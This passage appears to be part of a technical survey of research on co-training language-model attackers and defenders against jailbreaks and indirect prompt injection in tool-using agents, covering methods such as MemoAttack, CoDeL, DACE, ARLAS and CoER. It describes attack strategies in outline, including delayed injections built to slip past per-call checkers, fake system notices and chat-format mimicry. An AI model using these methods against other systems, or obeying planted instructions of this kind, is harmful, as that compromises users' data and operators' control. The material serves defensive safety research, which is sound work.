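To decide which strategies to show the attacker, MemoAttack estimates two chances for each strategy m: that it will bring the attack closer to success, and that it will complete the jailbreak. It doesn't rank strategies by these estimates directly. It draws a random value θ from each estimate's probability distribution and combines the two:

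$$U(m)=\omega_{\text{prog}}\,\theta_m^{\text{prog}}+\omega_{\text{succ}}\,\theta_m^{\text{succ}}$$

The weights ω are fixed. Thompson sampling favours strategies with good records but sometimes picks one with little evidence behind it, because an uncertain estimate has a wide distribution and occasionally produces a high draw. MemoAttack then adjusts each draw for how well the strategy suits the current state of the attack, and lowers it for retired strategies.

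The team removed parts of the system one at a time and attacked Qwen3.5, a large open model from Alibaba, with 150 harmful requests and up to 80 attempts per request. The last column counts only the requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Version | Requests broken | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.3% | 12.1 |
| No mutation or invention | 86.0% | 19.5 |
| No promotion, retirement or elimination | 82.0% | 21.2 |
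| Memory with random selection | 78.7% | 26.0 |
| No memory | 72.0% | 25.4 |

Picking strategies from the memory at random worked only slightly better than having no memory, so most of the memory's value came from choosing the right strategy for the situation.

In a longer run of 400 requests, the average number of attempts fell from 19.7 over the first 50 requests to 10.9 over the last 50. This fits the idea that experience accumulates, but there was no memory-free run over the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the memory.

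The target model stayed the same throughout these tests. Retiring and reactivating strategies seems even better suited to co-training, where a strategy that has stopped working may start working again, but Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments on defence.

### CoDeL: search statistics against a changing defender

*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) hardens tool-using agents against indirect prompt injection and keeps a memory of past attacks while the defender is learning. The attacker uses Monte Carlo tree search, which arranges the options in a tree and focuses on branches that have done well while still trying the others. Each user task has its own tree with three levels: the turn at which the planted text appears, the attack method, and the exact wording. A language model proposes the methods and wordings, starting from 20 general patterns such as impersonating an authority or faking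 a tool's output.

The search prioritises attacks that take effect late. Yang and colleagues had noticed that many defences rely on two signs of an attack: an instruction unrelated to the task and an immediate change in the agent's behaviour. They rewrote 48 injections from the AgentDojo benchmark, keeping the attacker's goals but making them look like part of a plausible workflow, so that the agent made several reasonable tool calls before acting on them. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a separate model that checks each tool call.

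Attack latency measures this delay. If the planted text appears at turn t_inj and the agent first acts on the attacker's goal at turn t_dev, then

$$\Lambda=t_{\text{dev}}-t_{\text{inj}},\qquad \tilde\Lambda=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\Lambda)}{\max(|\mathcal T_{\text{clean}}|,\,|\mathcal T_{\text{as}}|)}\right)$$

The denominator is the task's length without an attack or with the successful attack, whichever is longer. If the text appears at turn 2 and the agent goes wrong at turn 5 of a ten-turn task, the latency is 3 and the normalised latency is 0.3.

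At each branching point u, the search moves to the option v with the highest score:

$$\frac{N_v^{\text{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}$$

N_v is the number of attacks that have passed through v, N_v^succ is the number of successful ones, and Λ̃_v is their average normalised latency. N_u is the same count for the branching point, and C is 1.414. The second term is large for rarely tried options, and the search always tries untried options first.

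The first term multiplies success rate by latency, so it is 0.16 for a branch that succeeds 40% of the time with a latency of 0.4, but only 0.08 for one that succeeds 80% of the time with a latency of 0.1. If the agent obeys an attack at once, latency is zero, so the first term is zero however often the attack works, the same as for an attack that never works.

After every attack, the system updates the counts along the path it took through the tree. These counts carry over between training rounds without decaying, even though the defender changes. Suppose ten of the first 15 attacks on a branch succeed and the defender then learns to stop them all. After 15 more attempts, the recorded success rate is still 33%, and after another 15 it is 22%. The second term of the score reduces the effect of these outdated counts. For an option that has received 15 of its parent's 30 attempts, this term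 is about 0.67, far larger than most values of the first term, so the search soon returns to less-used branches.

Only the attacker reads this memory. The defender trains on newly found attacks and some tasks that contain no attack, so it is trained on an old attack again only if the search rediscovers it. The defender's reward has separate scores for safety, progress on the user's task and correct formatting.

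On AgentDojo, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model this way lowered the attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%. The share of tasks the model completed when not under attack rose from 63.2% to 77.9%, and the share it completed safely under attack rose from 43.2% to 83.1%. A full run took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, and the attacker's model calls cost roughly $20.

Yang and colleagues also tested the defender, without further training, on two suites that adapt their injections to the defence under test. Attacks against it succeeded 8.1% of the time on AutoDojo and 12.4% on ASPI, compared with 18.9% and 17.5% for Meta-SecAlign. The defender's rates are two and three times its rate on AgentDojo. Both suites build on AgentDojo, so adaptation probably explains much of the increase, though other differences between the tests may contribute.

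Replacing the tree search with a fixed set of attacks raised attack success on AgentDojo to 9.7%, and removing latency from the search raised it to 7.0%. But no experiment emptied the trees between rounds, so we don't know how much keeping the old counts helps.

### SSP: replaying past failures

A defender can also use a memory of past attacks, by training again on those that once beat it. Wang, Wang and colleagues do this in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) with Safety Self-Play (SSP), where a single model plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each response from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance. The system converts this score into a defence reward between 0 and 1, and the attack reward is 1 minus the defence reward.

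SSP stores failures on both sides. When an attack earns too little, the original harmful request goes into one pool, so that the attacker can try it again. When a defence earns too little, the attack prompt goes into another. The system chooses items to replay by the priority

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

where r̄_i is the latest reward for item i, n_i is the number of times the system has replayed it, N is the number of items in the pool, and c is a constant. Hard items and rarely replayed items come first.

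After each replay, the new reward overwrites the old one, and the attack is removed from the pool if the new reward reaches a threshold. One good response is therefore enough to remove an attack. If an attack still draws a harmful answer 30% of the time and the defender otherwise refuses, the first replay has a 70% chance of removing it.

The next table gives attack success rates averaged over six attack methods, including GCG, PAIR and TAP.

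| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.7% | 74.9% |
| Self-play without replay | 5.1% | 6.5% |
| Replay without the priority formula | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| Full SSP | 2.0% | 5.3% |

Self-play accounts for nearly all of the improvement, and replay removes some of the remaining vulnerability. On Mistral, the priority formula hardly mattered, and results against GCG, PAIR and TAP were slightly better without it. The experiment measures general robustness and does not test whether the defender forgets earlier attacks.

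SSP's reward covers only responses to attacks, so it doesn't directly discourage over-refusal. After training, the Qwen defender refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, although the other defences in the comparison refused more. The Qwen defender's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 91.6% to 87.2%.

### DACE's grid of attack types

DACE, from Yu and colleagues, gives the attacker and defender a shared memory of successful attacks. It stores the text of each attack, labels its type, and estimates how dangerous it still is. The attacker earns reward for filling gaps in the memory, and the defender trains on samples from it.

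The types form a grid of 12 risk categories (such as violent crime, privacy and elections) and 10 attack styles (such as role-play, slang, technical terms, emotional manipulation and historical scenarios). Each of the 120 cells combines one category with one style. The attacker first learns from about 40,000 example rewrites, each labelled with its cell. Training then alternates between the attacker and the defender every 15 steps, as in *MAGIC*.

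The coverage reward depends on how much a new attack x would even out the stored collection 𝒜. Yu and colleagues measure evenness with the entropy H of the collection's distribution over the cells, the same quantity they use to define strategy collapse:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\ \frac{H(p_{\mathcal A\cup\{x\}})-H(p_{\mathcal A})}{\max_b\big[H(p_{\mathcal A\cup\{x_b\}})-H(p_{\mathcal A})\big]}\right)$$

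The numerator is the change in entropy from adding x. The denominator is the largest change that any single attack could make, where x_b is a hypothetical attack in cell b. Without the denominator, the reward would shrink as the collection grew, since one more attack barely changes the entropy of a collection of thousands.

Suppose a collection contains 70 role-play attacks, 20 translation attacks and 10 jargon attacks. Another jargon attack earns the full reward of 1, because jargon is the rarest type. A translation attack earns 0.54. A role-play attack earns nothing, however original its wording, because it would make the collection less even. The attacker receives the full amount if the attack works and half if it fails. This is added to its ordinary reward for beating the defender.

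The attacker labels each attack with its cell, so it could gain extra coverage reward by labelling an ordinary role-play attack as something rare. To check for this, the team had a separate classifier label 4,000 rewrites at each of three points in training. Its labels matched the attacker's on both category and style for 94% to 96% of the rewrites, with no downward trend. The mismatches earned no more coverage reward than the matches, so they were probably borderline cases rather than a way of gaming the reward.

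### How DACE chooses and deletes attacks

At each step of the defender's training, DACE combines 64 new attacks with 32 from the memory. To choose the 32, it estimates the chance p that each stored attack would still succeed. It treats every replay as a trial that either succeeds or fails. Before any trials, all values of p are equally likely. After s successes and f failures,

$$p\sim\text{Beta}(1+s,\ 1+f),\qquad \hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

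In this Beta–Bernoulli model, the Beta distribution describes which values of p are plausible given the results, and p̂ is its mean. An attack with one success and one failure has the same estimate, 0.5, as an attack with ten of each, but its distribution is about twice as wide. SSP keeps only each attack's latest reward and replay count, so the stored reward can't reflect this difference.

DACE uses Thompson sampling, as MemoAttack does. It draws a random value from each attack's distribution and replays the 32 attacks with the highest draws. At the start of each round, it multiplies every s and f by 0.9. This widens the distributions again and gradually reduces the influence of old results, which came from attacks on an earlier defender.

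An attack enters the memory with one success and no failures. After a replay, DACE deletes the attack if its estimate is below 0.45 and s + f is greater than 2. The table shows an attack that the defender refuses once in each of the next two rounds.

| Event | s | f | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack succeeds and enters the memory | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | Kept |
| Counts decay, then the defender refuses | 0.9 | 1 | 0.49 | Kept |
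| Counts decay, then the defender refuses again | 0.81 | 1.9 | 0.38 | Deleted |

One refusal is never enough, because s + f is then at most 2. (One appendix of the DACE paper says that deletion takes at least three failures, but this contradicts the paper's own rule, and another appendix gives the figure as two.)

DACE samples four responses each time it replays an attack and counts the replay as a success for the attack if any response is unsafe. This lowers the risk of deleting an attack that still works. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail two replays in a row with probability 0.7⁸, or about 6%, because all eight responses would have to be safe. With only one response per replay, that probability would be 0.7², or 49%.

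Weaker attacks are still easy to lose. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of failing eight times in a row, but someone who could send it 20 times would have an 88% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that the defender doesn't change between replays. In practice it trains on each replayed attack, which should make refusals more common.

Deleting attacks that the defender now resists also seems to undercut the purpose of the memory. In the three-style game, a defender that had learned to block role-play would soon have no role-play attacks left to practise on, and could forget how to block them. DACE partly guards against this by lowering a cell's count when it deletes an attack, so new attacks of the same type earn the attacker more coverage reward. If the weakness returns, the attacker still has to find it again.

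Deletion may also be fairly rare, because an attack must be refused twice before it is deleted. A run of ten rounds, with 15 defender steps each, makes 4,800 replays in total, and the memory can hold 4,000 attacks, so many attacks are probably never refused twice.

### Separating variety from replay

Yu and colleagues trained versions of DACE with parts removed, all on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second column gives the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks, and the third gives the share of the 120 cells that contained at least one stored attack at the end of training. For the last column, the team took 4,000 attacks that each version had stored around step 100 of 300 and replayed them against that version's final defender.

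| Version | WildJailbreak attacks (%) | Cells filled (%) | Early attacks that still worked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 19.8 | not reported | not reported |
| MAGIC with the grid | 19.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Replay only | 17.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Grid and coverage reward, no replay | 16.0 | 99.1 | 24.5 |
| Grid and replay, no coverage reward | 15.0 | 34.7 | 9.4 |
| Full DACE | 6.8 | 100 | 7.3 |

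The coverage reward keeps the attacks varied, and replay helps the defender keep resisting earlier ones. Without the coverage reward, the attacker used only about a third of the cells, though the defender still resisted most of the attacks it had seen. The attacks were varied when replay was removed, but a quarter of the early ones still worked at the end of training.

The versions stored different attacks, so the last column isn't a perfectly fair comparison between them. Comparing older and newer attacks within one version avoids this problem. Without replay, 24.5% of the attacks from around step 100 worked against the final defender, compared with 12.8% of those from around step 300. With the full method, the rates were 7.3% and 8.1%. Older attacks worked more often than newer ones only without replay, which is what would happen if the defender forgot how to resist them.

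Either mechanism alone improved only slightly on MAGIC, while the two together cut MAGIC's rate by about two thirds. These results come from a single run of each version, so the order of the middle rows means little. The gap between MAGIC and full DACE is much more reliable, because over three runs of each, MAGIC averaged 19.7% and DACE 6.9%, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 0.7 points.

Starting without the labelled examples was the most damaging change. WildJailbreak's attacks then succeeded 30.1% of the time, even though the attacker eventually filled 95% of the cells. Exploring widely from the start seems to matter more than reaching broad coverage later.

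### Unseen attacks and different judges

The team also tested the models against five published attack methods not used in training, with 320 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Each cell lists the attack success rates in per cent for the original model, MAGIC's defender and DACE's defender, in that order.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 25.6 / 13.4 / 12.2 | 26.7 / 16.9 / 5.6 |
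| GCG | 43.9 / 11.3 / 10.3 | 20.6 / 13.4 / 2.2 |
| PAIR | 44.4 / 25.3 / 17.8 | 37.2 / 20.9 / 7.2 |
| TAP | 63.8 / 35.6 / 33.4 | 45.9 / 24.7 / 10.0 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 / 24.4 / 22.2 | 34.7 / 20.3 / 7.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 / 54.7 / 42.8 | 59.7 / 26.6 / 22.8 |

DACE did better than MAGIC in every row, but on Qwen four of the six differences are about two points or less, which is seven requests or fewer in a single run. The improvement on Llama is larger and more consistent. AutoDAN-Turbo, the only one of these attackers with a lasting memory of its own, remained the most successful against both defenders. The GCG test was weaker than it could have been because the attack strings were optimised against another model rather than the defender.

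The results also depend on the choice of judge. Qwen3Guard both supplied the training rewards and produced the WildJailbreak figure of 6.8%. When the team rescored DACE's defender with two independent judges, WildGuard and GPT-4o, the rate was 25.7% with both. MAGIC's defender scored 46.7% with WildGuard and 26.2% with GPT-4o, so DACE led by 21 points with the first but by only half a point with the second. Yu and colleagues accept that the near-zero rates came from testing with the training judge, but stress that DACE still ranks ahead of MAGIC on most measures with either independent judge.

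### Attacks that no memory contains

A memory holds only what some attacker has already found. Filling the grid doesn't solve this, because people chose its categories and styles in advance. DACE's attacker may write prompts that fit no cell. Those that work enter the memory but earn no coverage reward.

By the end of training, every cell of DACE's grid contained a successful attack. X-Teaming's multi-turn attacks still broke DACE's Qwen defender on 79.1% of requests, compared with 85.4% for MAGIC's defender. The grid describes single messages, and the defender never trained on a conversation.

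The memory can lack even simple attacks. Yu and colleagues gave 600 harmful requests to DACE's trained attacker and to an ordinary chat model with no attack training, and had each rewrite them once. Against four models from outside the training loop, the trained attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time on average, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary model. Against DACE's own defender, the trained attacker succeeded only 5.3% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary model. Yu and colleagues read the trained attacker's low rate as a sign of a strong defence, but the fact that it did worse than the ordinary model also suggests that the defender had adapted to this particular attacker. The ordinary model probably succeeded with kinds of prompts that the trained attacker had stopped writing, in which case few such prompts would have reached the memory.

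## Training against past attackers and defenders

A frozen copy of an old attacker can write new attacks for each new defender, while a stored attack always uses the same words. For example, if an agent ignores the first planted instruction and continues its task, the old attacker can read what the agent did next and plant another instruction that fits the agent's response. The frozen attacker can't learn new methods, but it can apply the ones it has to a defender it never trained against.

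Training against frozen defenders has a similar benefit for the attacker. An earlier defender may act on a fake system notice that the current one ignores, or take different steps in the same task. An attacker that faces several defenders has to learn what each one is vulnerable to, and it gets less reward for relying on a single trick.

### Past opponents in games

Training against past opponents comes from work on game-playing agents. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) trained simulated bodies to race and fight one another. When each agent faced only its newest opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Drawing opponents at random from older versions made training more stable and the resulting agents more robust.

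OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that only has to beat its immediate predecessor needs few strategies and forgets the rest. Every ten iterations, the developers added the current agent to the pool of past opponents. They gave each opponent i in the pool a quality score q_i and chose it with probability proportional to e^{q_i}. An opponent's score fell when the current agent beat it, so training concentrated on the past versions that could still beat the current agent.

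*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) extended training with populations to language-model attackers, which came to differ in both topics and methods. In early experiments for GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker trained against one defender often narrowed to a few strategies, while an attacker trained against many learned to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses.

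### ARLAS: a defender that meets every earlier attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, applied the idea to web agents. Their method, ARLAS, gives an agent small tasks on simplified web pages, along with invented private data such as a password. At each step, the attacker reads the page and adds text to it, and the agent then chooses an action. The attacker earns 1 and the agent −1 if any of the private data appears in the agent's tool calls. The scores swap if the agent finishes the task, and both get −1 if it fails without leaking anything. (The paper calls this a zero-sum game, but the last outcome makes it general-sum.)

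Both models start by imitating successful episodes from larger models, because untrained models rarely succeed at either role. Reinforcement learning then updates both in every iteration. In iteration i, the agent faces an attacker drawn at random from all i versions so far, with equal probability, much as in fictitious play. The attacker trains only against the newest agent, so it gains nothing from attacks that work only on weaker agents. The drawback of equal weighting is that by iteration 15 the newest attacker appears in only about 7% of the agent's episodes.

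On Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the final attacker extracted private data from the original agent in 55% of episodes and from the final agent in 37%. But when attacker and agent came from the same stage of training, the rate rose from 2% at the start to 37% at the end, so the attacker improved faster than the agent. In a separate comparison, ARLAS's attacker succeeded 34% of the time against the ARLAS agent, which had trained against past attackers, and 41% against an agent that had trained only with the latest attacker.

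The results elsewhere were weaker. On AgentDojo, which wasn't used in training, attack success fell from 6.3% to 5.4%. It was 6.6% when the agent trained without the old attackers, and an earlier adversarial method called SPAG matched ARLAS's 5.4%. On Qwen3 14B, the final attacker succeeded 12% of the time against the original agent and 17% against the trained one. The attacker had trained against recent versions of the agent and probably learned to exploit their specific weaknesses, which training against old attackers can't prevent.

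Wang and colleagues also report that the attacks grew more diverse. But their measure pools the attacks from all versions of the attacker up to a given iteration, so it can rise even if each version is repetitive, as long as later versions repeat different attacks from earlier ones. They acknowledge that limited computing power restricted them to two models.

### CoER: past opponents for both sides

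*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) keeps past versions of the attacker and the defender. Both models start from Qwen3.5-9B, and the agents use tools in seven simulated settings, including banking, shopping, travel and GitHub. The attacker can plant text in several tool results during one task. Before each attempt, it sees the agent's actions and its own earlier attempts, but not the agent's private reasoning. In one shopping task, the agent ignored the first injection and decided to search more widely. The next injection claimed that the search results were incomplete and that the full catalogue required a verification step, which was the attacker's goal.

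These reactions raise the attacker's success rate. With up to three injections per task, a trained attacker succeeded against the original agent in 38.75% of cases, compared with 29.57% when it had no record of the agent's actions or its own attempts. The gap is a rough measure of how much a live opponent adds, although it isn't a direct comparison of stored attackers with stored text.

Training begins with the attacker alone. Two stronger models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0, attack the original agent, and automatic checks select 3,995 conversations in which the attack succeeded. The attacker trains on every message in them, including early attempts that failed, so it can learn how to revise an attack as well as how to complete one.

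The attacker and defender then both train with reinforcement learning. Programs check the agent's actions and the final state of the simulated accounts to determine separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent finished the task.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds, whether or not the task is finished | 1 | −1 |
| Attack fails, task finished | 0.05 | 1 |
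| Attack fails, task unfinished | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The attacker gets the 0.05 only if all its attempts were in the correct format. If S is the share of tasks the defender finishes without being compromised (safe completion) and A is the attack success rate, the defender's average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R_D]=1.2\,S-0.8\,A-0.2$$

CoER penalizes giving up only slightly, whereas ARLAS penalizes it as severely as a leak. Suppose a defender that carries on will fall for the attack with probability p and otherwise finish the task safely. Under CoER, its expected reward is 1 − 2p for carrying on and −0.2 for giving up, so it should give up only when p exceeds 60%. Under ARLAS, giving up is never better than carrying on.

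Zhang and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). An extra network for each role predicts the final reward from a partial run, which helps assign credit to individual messages. GRPO, the group-based method, took seven to eight times as long per step in their tests. When they trained defenders on fixed attack templates alone, the PPO-trained defender reached 46.70% safe completion against a trained attacker, compared with 36.90% for the GRPO-trained defender.

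### How CoER chooses opponents

A quarter of the training runs contain no attack. The rest divide as follows:

| Attacker | Defender | Share of attacked runs | Who learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Current | 40% | Both |
| Past | Current | 25% | Defender |
| Current | Past | 25% | Attacker |
| Fixed template | Current | 10% | Defender |

The current attacker therefore supplies just over half of the attacks the defender trains on, far more than the newest attacker's share in late ARLAS training. Past opponents also take a lot of compute to run, occupying 16 of the 56 graphics processors used for co-training.

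CoER keeps only four past models per role ready for use. It saves a candidate every ten versions of the model and considers changing the pool every 20. A new candidate holds a trial slot until it has at least 32 scored runs in each of the seven settings. Its fitness S_i is its average reward in each setting, averaged over the settings. The system then fills the regular slots by weighted random draws, with

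$$p_i=\frac{S_i-\min_j S_j+0.01}{\sum_k\left(S_k-\min_j S_j+0.01\right)}$$

If three past attackers have fitness scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, their weights are 0.21, 0.11 and 0.01. The strongest therefore has a 64% chance of getting the first slot, and the weakest has a 3% chance. When there are at least twice as many candidates as regular slots, the system also discards the weaker half of the candidates.

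This rule favours difficult opponents, so it can stop the defender from training against methods it has learned to resist. Deleting stored attacks that no longer work can have the same effect.

### Fine-tuning on safe demonstrations

After co-training, CoER freezes the attackers and runs them against two stronger agents, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on the training tasks. It keeps the runs in which the stronger agent resisted the attack and finished the task. It then removes runs with tool errors or too much repetition and keeps at most one per task configuration, which leaves 4,907 demonstrations. It adds 853 successful runs without injections so that the defender also trains on ordinary tasks. The co-trained defender then learns to imitate every message and tool call that the stronger agents produced in these runs.

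The demonstrations supply complete examples for tasks on which the defender would almost always fail, where reinforcement learning has little to reinforce.

The next table compares the resulting defenders on 1,187 test cases. The attacker comes from CoER's co-training and is frozen, but it still adapts its injections during each task. Each figure is an average over three evaluation runs of the finished model.

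| Defender | Attack success (%) | Safe completion (%) | Tasks finished when not attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.31 | 39.60 | 77.92 |
| PPO on fixed templates | 31.03 | 46.70 | 75.58 |
| Co-trained without past opponents | 28.14 | 52.93 | 80.04 |
| Co-trained with past opponents | 25.78 | 54.84 | 79.19 |
| Full CoER, with fine-tuning | 0.22 | 76.24 | 80.47 |

Co-training made the agent safer without reducing its ordinary ability, but a quarter of attacks still worked. In a single evaluation, attacks compromised the co-trained defender in 11.87% of cases where the task normally took up to three tool calls, but in 39.74% of cases where it normally took eight or more. Fine-tuning lowered the rate on these longer tasks to 0.52%, though the agent still finished only 54.29% of them safely.

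### How much past opponents help

Zhang and colleagues trained four versions to find out which side benefits from training against past opponents. They trained each version once and tested it before fine-tuning. The last column gives the success rate of each version's attacker against the original model, counting only runs in which the agent reached an injection.

| Who faces past opponents | Attack success (%) | Safe completion (%) | Attacker's success against original model (%) |
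|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 28.48 | 51.73 | 57.40 |
| Defender only, as in ARLAS | 27.97 | 52.15 | 58.20 |
| Attacker only | 27.55 | 52.65 | 63.10 |
| Both sides | 26.37 | 54.09 | 65.65 |

Training both sides against past opponents raised safe completion by 2.36 points, or 28 of the 1,187 cases. This is weak evidence because each version was trained only once. The three evaluation runs in the previous table show a similar gap, but they repeat only the test, so they can't rule out a lucky training run. Repeated training runs of AdvGRPO often varied by more than this gap.

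The effect on the attacker is larger, and most of it appears when the attacker faces past defenders. More practice doesn't explain the gain, because the attacker learned from only 65% of the attacked runs when both sides faced past opponents, compared with 90% when neither did. Varied defenders seem to produce better attackers, as Wallace and colleagues found, but in CoER the stronger attacker made only a small difference to the defender that trained with it.

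### Dividing the credit for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, but it could work for several reasons. The stronger agents' demonstrations might be enough by themselves, or the defender might also need co-training first, or demonstrations recorded under the co-trained attackers. Zhang and colleagues tested these explanations in a two-by-two experiment, fine-tuning either the original model or the co-trained defender on demonstrations recorded under either fixed attacks or the co-trained attackers. The task configurations, stronger agents, amount of data and number of updates were the same in all four conditions. Each cell gives attack success followed by safe completion, in per cent.

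| Starting model | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under co-trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.00 / 58.97 | 5.98 / 66.98 |
| Co-trained | 9.01 / 65.04 | 0.25 / 75.40 |

Co-training helped as a source of both defenders and attacks, and slightly more as a source of attacks. Safe completion is 16.4 points higher with the strongest combination than with the weakest. Starting from the co-trained defender adds an average of 7.2 points (6.1 with one set of demonstrations and 8.4 with the other). Using the co-trained attackers to record the demonstrations adds an average of 9.2 points (8.0 or 10.4, depending on the starting model). By the same calculation, the starting model accounts for 5.9 points of the fall in attack success and the demonstrations for 8.9.

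Imitating stronger agents under fixed attacks, with no co-training, cut attack success from about 41% to 15% (top-left cell). Co-training alone cut it only to about 26%. A developer can therefore get most of CoER's improvement on this test without a co-evolving attacker, if it has a stronger and safer agent to imitate. GLM-5.2 was such an agent, since the same attacker compromised it in only 0.42% of cases. The developer of a leading model may have no such agent to imitate.

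### Attacking the finished defender

The 0.22% success rate comes from one attempt per case by one attacker. Zhang and colleagues also gave four stored attackers two attempts each and counted a case as broken if any attempt worked.

| Total attempts per case | Cases broken | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 37 | 3.12 |
| 8 | 59 | 4.97 |

Repetition alone can't explain this rise. If all eight attempts had been as weak as the first, they would have broken at most 24 cases. The seven later attempts broke an average of eight new cases each, so the stored attackers are stronger than they appeared on the first attempt. These attackers also came from the population that produced the fine-tuning demonstrations, which should have made them easier to resist.

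Raising the limit on injections within one task from one to no limit increased the attacker's success rate against the original model from 28.56% to 42.12%, but its success rate against the finished defender never exceeded 0.17%.

In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues froze the finished defender and resumed the attacker's reinforcement learning from a checkpoint saved after 200 co-training updates. Among runs that reached an injection, the attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successes) after 30 more updates, and then stayed between 0.19% and 0.35% through the last measurement, 70 updates after the restart.

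This is good evidence against quick adaptation by that attacker, but weaker evidence that no attacker could do better. At a success rate of 0.36%, the attacker succeeds only about once in 280 runs, so it has few successes to learn from. It also starts with strategies from co-training that the defender had already adapted to, and it shares the defender's base model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models could find weaknesses that this one misses. A more demanding test would start from a different, stronger model and provide enough successful examples for it to learn from.

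They did test against an outside attacker that they hadn't trained. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, GPT-5.4 wrote the injections and could revise each failed attack once. The table compares this test with three that use fixed attacks.

| Attack success (%) | Original | Co-trained | Full CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, plain injections | 7.49 | 4.34 | 0.00 |
| InjecAgent, with an added override instruction | 22.69 | 17.35 | 1.97 |
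| AgentDyn, one fixed template | 31.79 | 17.14 | 2.50 |
| AgentLAB, GPT-5.4 as attacker | 37.41 | 15.81 | 14.12 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the remaining vulnerability to fixed attacks, but it only reduced GPT-5.4's successful attacks from 150 to 134 of 949 cases. Co-training accounts for nearly all of the improvement here, although it seemed to contribute less in the main test. The near-zero rates in the main test therefore seem to depend partly on having trained against CoER's own attackers. Some of the difference may also come from AgentLAB's attack goals, which were of types absent from training. It is unclear whether demonstrations alone would have done as well as co-training, because nobody ran this test on the original model fine-tuned under fixed attacks.

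In some settings, fine-tuning also made the agent finish fewer tasks. Under AgentDyn's template on the travel tasks, safe completion fell from 82.14% to 67.14% while attack success stayed at 2.86%. But on AgentLAB, safe completion rose from 70.39% to 77.13%.

### Storing the attacks instead

*AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with a web agent, storing past attacks but not the attackers that wrote them. The agent trains in a simulation where a language model predicts each new web page. Each round mixes clean tasks, new injections and injections from earlier rounds. The system discards the old outcomes and has the current agent attempt every task again, so the training signal reflects the agent's present weaknesses. Storing only the text loses little here, because the attacker in training writes its injection after seeing only the goal and the first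 page.

Stored text also makes comparisons between agents cleaner, because every agent faces the same injections. A frozen attacker that reacts to the agent will write different injections for different agents, so testing two agents against it "matches the attacker, not the attack", as Hashmi and colleagues put it. One agent can then look safer because it prompted weaker attacks.

They still tested their agent against reactive attackers. Against the three attackers saved during training, the share of tasks it completed rose from 48.07% to 57.48%. Two thirds of that gain came from an earlier stage of training on ordinary tasks without attacks. Kimi-K3, a much stronger model that took no part in training, cut the original agent's completion rate from 74.89% to 23.00% with a single injection per task. The trained agent reached only 30.72% against it. Almost all of the improvement from 23.00%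 came by the end of the first adversarial round, before the agent had any earlier attacks to replay.

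## Testing a finished defender with adaptive attacks

Once co-training ends, developers freeze the defender and attack it again. The meaning of a low attack success rate depends on who attacks and how hard they try. The table lists the main tests, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Test | What passing it shows |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the training attacker | The defender learned more than the exact prompts it trained on. |
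| Public collections of static attacks | It resists methods that are already well known. |
| An outside attacker that revises its attempts | It withstands a limited search by an attacker it never trained with. |
| A fresh attacker trained against the frozen defender | Training from this starting model, with this budget, found no reliable weakness. |
| Skilled people with time and a prize | Experienced attackers with a reason to win also failed. |

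The first test is mild because the defender has already adapted to that attacker. Most of the co-training experiments described so far stop at the second or third test. CoER came close to the fourth, but its attacker resumed training from a co-training checkpoint instead of starting from scratch. Even the last test can't prove that a defender is secure, because someone may later build a better attacker.

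*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes two meanings of "adaptive". A defence-adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and uses that knowledge to plan the attack. An iterative-adaptive attacker revises each attempt after seeing the result of the last one. An attacker can do either without the other, so a test that includes only one may miss a weakness.

The order in the table is approximate, because a weak adaptive attacker can do worse than a good static attack. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the formatting chat models use to separate messages. In He and colleagues' tests, it succeeded in 30.5% of cases against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. Two adaptive searches, both run by a 4-billion-parameter attacker, succeeded in 7.5% and 17.5% of a smaller set of cases against the same model.

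### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each of their 12 defences. They drew on four kinds:

- **Gradient attacks** use the model's parameters to optimise a string of text. The team used this kind against only one defence.
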